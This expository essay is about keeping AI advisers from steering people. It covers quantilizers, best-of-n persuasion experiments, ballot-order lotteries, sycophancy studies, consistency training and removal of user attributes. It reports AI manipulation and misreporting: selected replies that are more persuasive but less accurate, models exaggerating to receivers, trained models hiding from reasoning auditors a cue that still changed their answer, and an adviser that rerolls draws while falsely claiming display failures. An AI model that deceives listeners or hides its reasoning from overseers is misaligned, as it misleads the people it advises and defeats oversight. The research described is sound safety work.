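The quantilizer is a compromise between a plain lottery and picking the favourite. Jessica Taylor proposed it while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. A quantilizer ranks the options by some score, keeps the top fraction *q* and draws one at random. At *q* = 1 it is the plain lottery, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, the idea was to gain some of the benefit of optimising without the strange extremes that result from maximising a score that leaves out something people care about.

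The main result has a short proof, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates in a more general form. Let *D*(*m*) be the probability of message *m* under the original lottery and *Q*(*m*) its probability under the quantilizer. Let *h*(*m*) be the harm that *m* does, which may be unknown but is never negative, and let *C* be the average harm under *D*. The quantilizer throws away the lower-ranked messages and scales up the rest, so it can't raise the probability of any message by more than a factor of 1/*q*:

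*Q*(*m*) ≤ *D*(*m*)/*q*

Multiplying both sides by *h*(*m*) and adding up over all messages gives

Σ *Q*(*m*) *h*(*m*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*m*) *h*(*m*) = *C*/*q*

A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth therefore does, on average, at most ten times as much harm as the original lottery. Keeping the top fraction *q* uses log₂(1/*q*) bits of selection, and each extra bit doubles the limit on average harm.

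In the clinic example, suppose the score is the surgery rate and a message's harm is the number of percentage points by which it raises that rate above 50 per cent. The survival frame does 20 points of harm and the other three summaries do none, so *C* is 5. The table and the prose tie for second place, so a coin toss decides which of them is in the top half with the survival frame.

| Draw from | Surgery | Average harm | Limit, *C*/*q* | Choosing rightly |
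|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four summaries | 50% | 5 points | 5 points | 74.4% |
| Top half by surgery rate | 60% | 10 points | 10 points | 74.4% |
| Top quarter by surgery rate | 70% | 20 points | 20 points | 70% |

The harm reaches the limit in every row because all of it comes from the message the clinic ranks highest. The share of patients who choose rightly is the same in the first two rows because drawing from the top half excludes the death frame, which misleads patients as much as the survival frame does. A clinic could therefore raise its surgery rate by ten points without lowering the usual measure of decision quality.

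A quantilizer that ranks messages by surgery rate still steers patients, though less than a maximiser would, so it isn't outcome-blind. Ranking messages by a standard that ignores the listener, such as completeness, would make it outcome-blind, and the limit would still hold.

*Explained simply quantilizers*, an online post, argues that the important part of Taylor's work is a further theorem. If we know only that the original lottery does a limited amount of harm on average, no rule offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer. The proof in Carey uses the worst case, where all the harm comes from the message whose probability the rule has raised the most. The average harm then grows by the same factor as that probability, so the best rule raises the probabilities of the highest-scoring messages by an equal factor, as a quantilizer does.

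The same post recommends drawing *N* options and taking the best, a simpler method that it describes as almost as good. A similar limit applies, because a message can't win unless it is drawn, and the probability that it appears among the *N* draws is at most *N* times its probability in a single draw. The average harm is therefore at most *N* × *C*, or 12 × *C* with 12 candidates. It would take a very unlucky pattern of harm to reach that limit.

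### Where the guarantee stops

The proof needs harm that can't go below zero. If the clinic's harm were the surgery rate minus 50, the survival frame would score +20 and the death frame −20, and the average over the four summaries would be zero. The formula would then promise zero harm from the top quarter, which in fact does 20 points. Carey shows how to repair the limit when no option can do more than a known amount of good, *c*. It becomes

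*C*/*q* + *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*

With *c* = 20 and *q* = 1/4, this allows 60 points, which is true but not very useful. If there is no limit on the good an option might do, only drawing from the original lottery has a guarantee, and quantilizers have none.

The guarantee also weakens over a conversation. An adviser that draws each reply from the top half can double the probability of a reply at every turn, so a particular seven-turn conversation can become 2⁷ = 128 times as likely as under plain random draws. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the known weaknesses of quantilizers. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts the method to multi-step decisions, where the system chooses a whole policy instead of a single action.

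Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. One was a pinball game where a system can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring part of people's recorded play, and they did better than a maximiser in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer, which kept the top 1 per cent, also clearly beat a system that copied all the recorded play in a task with a hopping robot. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying. Learning errors probably account for some of this, but for an adviser with a decent list of messages, the extra selection may not be worthwhile.

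### What selection adds in real conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct measurement. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, models argued for assigned positions drawn from a set of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged seven turns.

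The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted 12 replies in one experiment and 20 in another, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the comparison condition, the same model sent a reply without this selection step. This is close to comparing a message chosen by its predicted effect with one drawn at random.

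| Persuading models | Change in persuasion from selection |
|---|---|
| Open models (Llama 3.1, small and large) | +2.32 points |
| Commercial models, 12 candidates | −0.08 points, no detectable effect |
| Commercial models, 20 candidates | +0.80 points |
| Commercial models, weighted average | +0.63 points |

For the small Llama model, selection raised the total effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the commercial models gained less because their replies were more alike, leaving the predictor less to choose from. Training the open models to imitate 9,270 especially persuasive conversations, without selecting replies, did not make them significantly more persuasive.

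Selection also led the open models to make 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation, and the share of claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points, though nobody had asked for less accuracy. Across the experiments, messages with more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and a predictor trained on changes of mind presumably learns this pattern.

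Information about the participant mattered less. The researchers tried adding the person's starting opinion and reasons to the prompt, training on personal data, and giving the predictor details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1. A system that knew nothing about the individual could therefore get most of the benefit of selection, at least with the predictors of 2025.

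These gains look small given how much selection was involved. By the formula for best-of-*n*, choosing from 12 candidates allows up to 2.3 bits per turn, or about 16 bits over seven turns, compared with 2 bits for the choice among four summaries. The predictor was probably far from perfect, and Hackenburg and colleagues call their figure a likely lower bound because the candidates at each turn all followed the same instructions on how to persuade, so the system could not select between instructions as well. When they looked for the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, training and personalisation, the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect moved opinions by 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The group's 2026 comparison of AI with debaters, including four world champions, suggests that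 newer systems can produce more persuasive candidates.

The small Llama model moved people by about 9 points with selection and about 6 points when it sent ordinary replies. The ordinary replies were persuasive because the model had instructions to persuade and every draft followed them. Choosing at random among those drafts would therefore have removed only the 3 points that selection added.

### Lotteries on the ballot

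Elections have used chance to deal with a similar problem for decades. Some voters favour candidates near the top of the ballot, so whoever decides the order can influence the result without printing anything false. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* reports that the most common methods in US states are a random lottery and ordering by party. Other states put incumbents first, list candidates alphabetically or go by who filed earliest. Alphabetical order helps the same names every time, even though it isn't aimed at any candidate.

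California listed incumbents first in most statewide races until its supreme court struck down the practice in 1975. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, describe the lottery that replaced it. Officials put each letter of the alphabet into an identical opaque capsule, shake the container "vigorously" and draw the letters one by one in a public session. The letters, in the order drawn, form a new alphabet that sets the order of candidates in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each following district, the top name moves to the bottom.

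The drawing takes place after officials have certified the candidates, so hardly anyone can join or leave the list in response to it. An adviser's list of acceptable messages must likewise be fixed before the draw. If the clinic can still remove messages after seeing the result, it can reject the death frame as "unclear" and draw again until it gets a message it prefers. The adviser's draw can also be open to scrutiny, as the public drawing is. If the device records its random numbers, an auditor can replay the draw and confirm which message it picked.

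Ho and Imai used the lottery to measure the effect of ballot order on 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, they found no detectable effect for major-party candidates. In primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose, being listed first generally added one to three percentage points to those candidates' vote share. In nonpartisan races, it added about three. Ballot order might have changed the winner in up to 12 per cent of the primaries they studied.

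Other estimates are higher. A guide from the Center for Civic Design (2025) cites a 10-point advantage for George W. Bush in the 2000 presidential election from being listed first instead of last. Ho and Imai dispute a nearly identical figure for California, partly because the state draws only one alphabet per election, so differences between districts can look like effects of the order. They also note that testing many candidates separately will produce some large effects by chance. The guide's other example, a New York City study in which the advantage of being listed first exceeded the margin of victory, is more consistent with their results for primaries.

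Randomising ballot order gives every candidate the same chance of being listed first, but it doesn't remove the advantage of being first. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, examined more than 29,000 local elections in California with randomly assigned ballot orders and found that the candidates listed first got more votes.

Rotation goes further by cancelling much of the advantage within a single election, because each candidate comes first in roughly the same number of districts. A clinic could copy this by giving each summary to exactly a quarter of its patients. But if staff knew the sequence, they could book a suitable patient into the slot for the survival frame. Shuffling the sequence in secret within each batch of patients would prevent this. Neither method helps a patient who makes one decision after reading one summary.

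*Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* finds that when voters rank several candidates, some seem to fill in the ballot in patterns. This effect of layout doesn't depend on who comes first, so it may affect results even under full randomisation. Similarly, choosing a message at random wouldn't remove a slant that all the messages on the list share.

### Lists that lean

If the list of acceptable messages favours one frame, a random draw from it will too. Suppose a language model drafts ten versions of the survival frame, one table, one prose summary and one death frame, all true and complete enough to pass. With equal odds, the surgery rate is (10 × 70 + 50 + 50 + 30)/13, or about 64 per cent, close to the 70 per cent the clinic would get by sending everyone the survival frame.

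Over many messages, a slight lean in one direction matters more than the randomness. If 55 per cent of the messages push a listener's opinion up by one point and 45 per cent push it down by one point, the average push is a tenth of a point upward. After 100 messages, this drift comes to 10 points, about the same as the typical random movement. After 10,000 messages, the drift is 1,000 points and the typical random movement is only about 100, so the listener's opinion predictably rises.

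The developer can sort the messages into kinds, draw a kind and then draw a message of that kind. In the example with thirteen messages, treating the ten survival frames as one kind brings the surgery rate back to 50 per cent. But the result depends on the sorting. If the clinic counts "survival after one year" and "survival after five years" as separate kinds, the survival frame has two chances of being drawn. An adviser that helps to draw up the list can also steer the listener before any draw, through its choice of topic and emphasis. MIRI likewise notes that the safety of quantilizers in general depends heavily on the distribution they start from.

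An adviser that writes freely can run a practical version of the lottery by taking one reply from a language model, checking it against the standards and sending it without comparing it to others. The starting distribution is then whatever the model tends to write, including any persuasive habits from its training, as with the Llama model that moved people by 6 points without selection.

### Asking again

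A lottery loses its effect if somebody can repeat it until they like the result. Suppose a clinic employee can press the button up to four times for each patient and keep the summary most likely to lead to surgery. The survival frame comes up at least once with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68 per cent, and the surgery rate rises to about 64 per cent. This is best-of-*n* with *n* = 4, done by hand, so the same formula limits the selection to about 0.9 bits. With no limit on the number of presses, the clinic gets the survival frame every time and the rate returns to 70 per cent.

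An adviser could do this less openly, for example by reporting that a message failed to display or by splitting one question into several so that each gets its own draw. A developer can prevent much of this by making one draw for each case and storing the result, so that a repeated or reworded question gets the same message. Deciding whether a reworded question is a new one takes judgement, and the adviser shouldn't make that decision.

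Listeners can also select among messages. A patient who is afraid of waiting may keep asking for summaries until one makes surgery sound safe. The adviser isn't steering, since the patient is selecting the summary they want to hear, but the patient may still choose wrongly. Refusing to explain again would be worse for someone who didn't understand the first time. The adviser could instead show all the admissible summaries together to a patient who keeps asking, though this may not entirely remove the effect of framing.

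### Drawing the worst explanation

A lottery among acceptable messages is as likely to pick the least helpful one as the most helpful. One word-reader in four gets the table, and only 60 per cent of those who get it choose correctly, whereas 85 per cent would have done so with the prose summary. With a longer list, a patient might get a correct but clumsy text that nobody would have chosen deliberately.

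Tighter standards help more patients choose rightly. The earlier requirement to give the chances of both living and dying leaves only the table and the prose in the lottery. Half of the patients still choose surgery, but the share who choose rightly rises from 74.4 to 78.75 per cent. Each such cut also moves some of the selection from the lottery to whoever writes the standards. Going from four summaries to two uses one bit of selection, and a clinic that wanted more operations could use that bit to keep the survival frame and the table instead, which would raise the surgery rate to 60 per cent.

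Clarity is the hardest standard to write this way because judging it requires imagining a reader. If the clinic measures clarity by asking test patients factual questions about what they read, it selects messages by a listener response, which is what patients come to believe about the facts. That breaks the strict condition even if nobody looks at which treatment those patients would choose.

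## Keeping knowledge of the listener from the adviser

A developer who doesn't want to leave the choice of message to chance can instead withhold knowledge of the listener from the adviser. But a language model can learn about a listener from a stored profile, earlier conversations, an opinion in the question and the question's wording. Researchers have studied withholding at three levels.

| Method | What the adviser receives | What the developer changes | What counts as success |
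|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the profile | The question and the facts, with no profile, memory or stated opinion | The input | The answer no longer moves as it does when the profile is there |
| Consistency training | Everything the listener reveals | The model's training | The answer stays the same when the cues change |
| Removing the internal picture | Everything the listener reveals | The model's internal activity as it writes | The answer moves less, and other abilities survive |

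The basic test is the same for all three: hold the question and the facts fixed, vary the cues about the listener, and measure how far the message moves. Write *x* for the question and facts, as before, and *u* for the cues. An adviser passes if

π(*m* | *x*, *u*) = π(*m* | *x*, *u*′)

for every message *m* and every pair of cues *u* and *u*′. Models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a tester also has to measure that ordinary variation and look for movement beyond it. The cues can be indirect. *StabilityBench* (2026) builds conversation histories that vary in conversational style, stylistic instructions and the complexity of the language, because these can lead a model to guess a user's gender or social class.

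### Leaving out the profile

The simplest method is to give the adviser less information about the listener. How much this helps depends on how much that information was affecting the answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

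Each model answered with no context, with unrelated artificial conversations, with a student's own conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. In the researchers' regression, the profile raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The students' own conversations had a much smaller effect than the profile on these three models. The profile had no significant effect on GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, but the conversations raised Llama 4 Scout's rate by 25 points.

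Some of this increase had little to do with knowing the user. Unrelated conversations alone raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. The profile also came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suspect may have mattered more than the information in the profile. Deleting the profile but keeping the instruction may therefore lower the rate by less than these figures.

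In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used better controls, though with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each containing a claim and aimed at a particular persona, and counted how often 14 models agreed with a claim they should have challenged or qualified.

| Added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same persona | +6.97 points |
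| The same profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| Long conversation revealing a persona, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Profile of a different persona | Little change |
| Long technical conversation alone | −1.45 points |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Somebody else's profile had almost no effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. But personal conversation had an effect even when it came from a different persona, which suggests that a chatty, personal context can make models more agreeable even if it contains nothing useful about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend leaving profiles out, or summarising them differently, when a task calls for factual correction.

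A model's agreement with a user is only a rough measure of steering, because a model that flatters a user may not be steering them toward any particular decision. It may have learned to flatter from training on users' feedback. These experiments still show that a paragraph about the listener can change what a model tells them about the same facts, and that deleting the paragraph removes that effect.

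### Training the adviser to give the same answer

An adviser often has to see what the listener wrote, including their opinions. Consistency training lets the model read everything but trains it to answer as if the irrelevant parts weren't there. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two versions at Google DeepMind. Both start with a clean prompt, which is a multiple-choice question, and a wrapped prompt, which is the same question with a remark that the user prefers a particular wrong answer.

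Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's text. The model answers the clean prompt and is then trained to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Its own answers serve as the training examples, so nobody has to write ideal ones.

Activation consistency training, or ACT, works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Let *h*(*p*) be the activations for prompt *p*, and *h*₀(*p*) those of the original model before training. ACT minimises the average of

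‖*h*(wrapped) − *h*₀(clean)‖²

over all layers of the model and over the stretch of text with which both prompts end. The model therefore learns to finish reading the wrapped prompt in nearly the same internal state as if the user had expressed no opinion.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it read the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent. Copying the activations at a single layer raised the figure to only 65 per cent, so the user's opinion apparently affects the answer through many paths in the model.

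Training produced more modest results. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided sycophancy and its accuracy on the same general-knowledge test (MMLU) without the user's remarks.

| Model | Avoided sycophancy: before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
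| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

The open models improved by 10 to 15 points, with little loss of accuracy in most cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most suggestions, improved by about 3 points with BCT and hardly at all with ACT. The method may work less well for choosing among four true summaries, because that task lacks the single right answer and obvious cue that these questions have.

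Irpan and colleagues warn that a model can learn to ignore too much. The adviser should honour some remarks about the listener, such as a patient's "no tables, please", so whoever builds the pairs has to decide which remarks count as wrapping. The method also assumes that the answer to the clean prompt is good. If the adviser gives the survival frame to a patient it knows nothing about, consistency training will teach it to give that frame to everybody.

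Another problem is that BCT trains the model to reproduce the whole clean answer, which never mentions the cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that models trained this way became less likely to mention the cue when it still changed their answer. An auditor who reads a model's reasoning for remarks such as "the user seems to want B" would find fewer of them, even where the user's wish had decided the answer.

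Their alternative rewards only the behaviour that matters. Let *p* be the share of the model's responses that follow the cue when it is present, and *p*₀ the share that give the same answer when it is absent. Let *T* be 1 for a response that follows the cue and 0 otherwise. Each response to the cued prompt earns

−(*p* − *p*₀)(*T* − *p*)

If a cue raises the share of responses that follow it from 5 to 40 per cent, a response that follows it gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Training pushes the rates with and without the cue closer together, but the model can still mention the cue.

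Imran and colleagues trained two open models on one kind of cue and tested them on five others. On Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching and BCT reduced the influence of the new cues about equally. On GPT OSS 20B, only rate matching reduced it on average, because BCT made the model much more susceptible to one of the new cues. Rate matching mostly preserved how often the models mentioned the cue, although GPT OSS mentioned the training cue less often. It needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 128 responses to each version of each question. It doesn't need a clean prompt, so a clinic could use it to make an adviser choose each format at the same rate for every kind of patient.

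### Removing the model's picture of the listener

Developers can also look for what the model has inferred about the listener and delete it as the model writes. They usually look with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status inside LLaMa2Chat-13B. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) probed models after users had introduced themselves, whether or not they had stated such facts, and reports 100 per cent accuracy within the first half of every model's layers.

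A fact about the listener that a probe can detect inside a model may not affect the model's answer. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that demographic details shifted models' internal estimates of how expert a user was. Socioeconomic status also affected the replies, but race and gender affected only the internal estimates. To find out whether a fact affects the message, a developer therefore has to remove it and see whether the message changes.

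*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested whether hints about a user's race, gender or age change the films a model recommends. For each of 50 scenarios, the researchers wrote matched conversations on the same topics. One version included hints, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games, and the other had neutral filler. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child significantly changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while hints that the user was white changed none of them.

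The researchers subtracted the activations for the neutral version from those for the hinted version. In some conditions, the size of this difference closely tracked how far the recommendations moved, with correlations of up to 0.87. They then averaged the differences for each attribute to get a direction *v* of length 1, and changed the activations *h* while the model wrote:

*h*′ = *h* − α *v*(*v* · *h*)

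The product *v* · *h* measures how much of the attribute's direction is present. At α = 1 the operation removes exactly that amount, and at higher values it pushes the model in the opposite direction.

In Qwen3-8B, when users hinted at both race and age, removing the race direction at α = 5 lowered the share of films associated with the hinted race by about 13 percentage points. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. Measured by how far the recommendations moved in meaning, removal was up to 9.2 times as effective in Qwen3-8B as telling the model to ignore demographics. In Mistral-7B, that instruction sometimes moved the recommendations the wrong way. Accuracy on general knowledge fell by at most 2.8 points.

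The removal was less precise than this suggests. In 18 tests with two kinds of hint present, the targeted content fell significantly in seven, and the other kind stayed the same in only three of those seven. In Qwen, removing race also removed much of the response to age. Yan and colleagues point out that removing attributes could lose useful adaptation, such as suggesting suitable films to a child. They didn't test whether a probe could still find the attribute afterwards, so the guess may have remained in the model without showing in its answers.

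In a clinic, hiding a patient's age and race from an AI adviser matters less than hiding what the patient wants to hear. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) comes closer to addressing this. It asks models what they assume about a user, trains probes on the answers, and shifts the internal directions the probes identify to reduce sycophancy. Assuming that a user wants agreement is close to predicting their reaction, so that assumption seems a better target than a demographic guess.

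*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) suggests separating facts from presentation. Its tests on Llama 3.3 70B indicate that identity cues change which answers the model expresses but leave its knowledge intact. The proposed system therefore retrieves content without regard to identity, then adapts the presentation to the user. This should protect a patient from getting worse facts because of their education. It wouldn't restrain the clinic's adviser, because all four summaries contain the same facts and the adviser steers through how it presents them.

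### Cues in the listener's own words

Deleting a listener's profile hides little from the adviser if the listener's messages contain the same information. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined the claim that Llama 2 forms an internal representation of its user. It compared the published probes with a classifier that only counted words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

| User's attribute | Probe inside the model | Word and letter counts |
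|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The counts did about as well using only the user's side of the conversation. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has formed a picture of the user, although it may have. The comparison also means a very crude program could recover most of what a clinic had deleted from its files. The users in these conversations were role-played, and real people probably reveal themselves less clearly.

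A listener's wording can also reveal their attitudes. Even without a profile, the models tested by Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrongly agreed with 34.2 per cent of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0 per cent of messages that signalled high openness. Jain and colleagues found that models' political explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the student's ordinary conversations. GPT 4.1 Mini described the student's views at least somewhat accurately for 71 per cent of students, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 per cent.

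A clinic could have another system rewrite each question in neutral language before the adviser sees it. This would remove the patient's spelling, slang and tone, but not the topic, and the adviser would still have to reply in a language the patient reads. Some cues are also medically relevant. A patient who says they can no longer climb the stairs has hinted at their age, but has also reported a symptom the adviser needs to know about. Imran and colleagues note that such information is often spread through a text, so deleting a single passage wouldn't remove it.

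### When the adviser knows what the listener wants

The opposite experiment is to tell a model exactly what the listener wants and see how it uses that knowledge. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a standard game from economics. The model sees a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it to the listener, who then picks a number *a*. The listener loses (*a* − ω)², so they do best by matching ω. The model loses (*a* − ω − *b*)², so it does best when the listener picks a number that is too high by *b*. The model knows both formulas and its own bias *b*.

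In theory, a receiver who knows about the bias won't trust an exact figure, and the model can credibly report only a rough range. With *b* = 0.12, the most informative arrangement has two ranges, 0 to 0.26 and 0.26 to 1, and the receiver picks the midpoint, 0.13 or 0.63. At the boundary, the ideal pick for the model is 0.26 + 0.12 = 0.38, halfway between the two midpoints, so it gains nothing by misreporting the range.

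Eight models played the game, with instructions that were neutral, told the model to maximise its own payoff, or stressed honesty. The researchers collected 39,569 messages, including those from some later variations. Under these three instructions, the models typically reported the true number plus their bias, such as 0.62 when the number was 0.50 and the bias 0.12. At that bias, the messages carried about 82 per cent of the possible information, compared with a theoretical 18 per cent. Stressing payoff rather than honesty made almost no difference.

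Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages with a statistical receiver that learned the pattern and subtracted the bias, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. But a trusting person who took 0.62 at face value would pick exactly the number that suited the model best. When the researchers told the models how many ranges theory allows, those built for extended reasoning could often state the correct range. They didn't give ranges unprompted, and doing so wouldn't have helped them in this game, so we can infer little from the result about advisers that could benefit from being vague.

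When the bias was zero, every model reported the number exactly, though it still had information about what the receiver wanted. The exaggeration depended on the model's own stake. Giannouris and colleagues likewise got slanted summaries by giving models an institutional role and an objective. A clinic might therefore get more honest summaries by keeping its revenue targets out of the adviser's instructions than by hiding the patient's file from it.

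### Messages that work on nearly everyone

In the patient example, hiding whether a patient is a number-reader or a word-reader does not change what the adviser that sells operations tells patients. The survival frame sells the most operations in both groups, so the adviser sends it to everyone either way, and the surgery rate stays at 70 per cent.

The helpful adviser can no longer give number-readers the table, so it sends everyone the prose, which does best on average. Decision quality falls from 87.5 to 82.5 per cent. The whole loss falls on the number-readers, one in ten of whom now chooses wrongly because they get the prose instead of the table.

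The difference between the two advisers has a general form. Let *s*(*m*, *k*) be the score that an adviser expects from sending message *m* to a listener of kind *k*. Knowing the listener's kind is worth

E[max *s*(*m*, *k*)] − max E[*s*(*m*, *k*)]

where each maximum is over messages and each average is over kinds of listener. The first term picks the best message for each kind, and the second picks one message for everybody. For the clinic's adviser, both terms are 70. For the helpful adviser, they are 87.5 and 82.5.

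Withholding knowledge of the listener limits steering when people respond to the same message in opposite ways. Suppose one frame leads 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another, equally large group to choose surgery, and a second frame does the reverse. An adviser that knew each listener's group could get 70 per cent to choose surgery, while one that didn't could get only 50 per cent with any summary. Some persuasion probably depends on private fears or loyalties in this way. But in the large UK persuasion experiments, personalisation added less than half a point on average, so most of the effect there seems to have come from messages that work on people generally.

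Leaked cues would restore some of the helpful adviser's advantage. If it guesses each patient's kind correctly with probability *p* and sends the table or the prose accordingly, decision quality is 70 + 17.5*p* per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, it is 85.75 per cent. If accuracy is below about 71 per cent, the adviser would do better to send everyone the prose.

Without the profile, each adviser still picks the summary with the best predicted result, averaged over patients, so neither is outcome-blind. Testing them by varying the cues can't detect this. The clinic's adviser passes perfectly because its message never changes, while the fully informed helpful adviser fails as badly as possible because it gives the two kinds of patient completely different messages.

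## How far an adviser with no aim still moves people

Withholding the patient's profile, drawing the message at random and deleting a path from the score change how the adviser picks a message, but not how the message affects its reader. A patient who gets the survival frame leans towards surgery whether the adviser chose it to sell operations or drew it at random. As with path-specific objectives, how well blindness protects the listener therefore depends on how stable the listener's state is under unintended influence.

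### Stable and unstable attitudes

Some attitudes are probably stable in this sense. A patient who refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds is unlikely to change their mind because a summary gives the chance of living instead of the chance of dying. A patient's opinion of a treatment they first heard of an hour ago is much easier to change. News interests were not stable in the simulation described earlier, where even recommenders that chose topics at random caused some drift.

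Instability matters more when one adviser serves many people. Suppose each of 1,000 physicians has some habit of wording that unintentionally moves patients by 5 points, with either direction equally likely. If the habits are independent and each physician sees the same number of patients, the shifts largely cancel, typically leaving an overall shift of 5/√1000, or about 0.16 points. If a single AI adviser with one such habit replaces them all, the whole population moves 5 points in the same direction.

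### Swords, maces and a missing case

The remaining influence described so far is accidental, but Stuart Armstrong and Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that a system can also keep pushing people in a profitable direction after its designer has removed the control incentive. They criticise an early method related to the path-specific objective. Under this method, a system chooses posts by predicting what users would have clicked on if their opinions had not changed.

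In one example, a system in a mobile game chooses an opponent for each new player and scores higher when the player spends more on weapons. If the player loses to a skilled opponent who carries an expensive weapon, the player concludes that the weapon decided the fight and buys it. To prevent this, the designer has the system predict spending as if the match had not changed how the player ranks the weapons. The prediction still includes the match's other effects on the player, including what they learn about how to play.

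The protection works in the first version. The opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better in a fight. Either way, the player learns that swords are useful. With the ranking held fixed, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent it picks, so it has no incentive to show the expensive one.

The second version replaces the flashy sword with a flashy mace. The mace is as good as the longsword, but the two weapons require different skills. A player who loses to a mace starts to learn how to use one. In this example, the longsword has an invented price of $2 and the mace $10.

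| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Player's ranking | Purchase | Found in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equal | $2 | Yes |
| Mace | Mace | Mace first | $10 | Yes |
| Mace, with the ranking held fixed | Mace | Equal | Unknown | No |

The system needs the last row to calculate its score, but that row's value is missing because every player who learns about maces also comes to overrate them. The data fit two explanations. Purchases may depend on the ranking, in which case the missing value is $2 and the protection works. They may instead depend on skill, in which case the missing value is $10 and the system uses skill as a stand-in for the ranking, matching everyone with mace-wielders as if the designer had done nothing.

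More varied data would not necessarily solve this. The missing row might contain only a few odd players, such as an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of all players on that artist. Armstrong and Gorman conclude that when the protected variable shares information with something that still counts, the manipulation will generally either survive or be replaced by unpredictable behaviour.

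An author of the criticised design replied in the discussion. He agreed that the system may affect a variable as a side effect even without a control incentive, especially when the variable and the score are statistically dependent. A control incentive shows only whether changing the variable can be one of the system's subgoals. He and his colleagues had therefore started to say "instrumental control incentive", to distinguish this from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, since the system could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The author granted that there might be subtleties there.

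Both points seem right. If the system's causal model is correct, holding the ranking fixed removes the reason to change it. Armstrong and Gorman's objection applies to a model learned from data in which two causes always occur together. Such pairs are common in advice. For example, a detailed description of an operation teaches patients what will happen and may also make them less afraid of it. If a clinic wants to give credit for the knowledge but not for the reduced fear, an adviser trained on its records could attribute the extra bookings to knowledge and send everyone the description.

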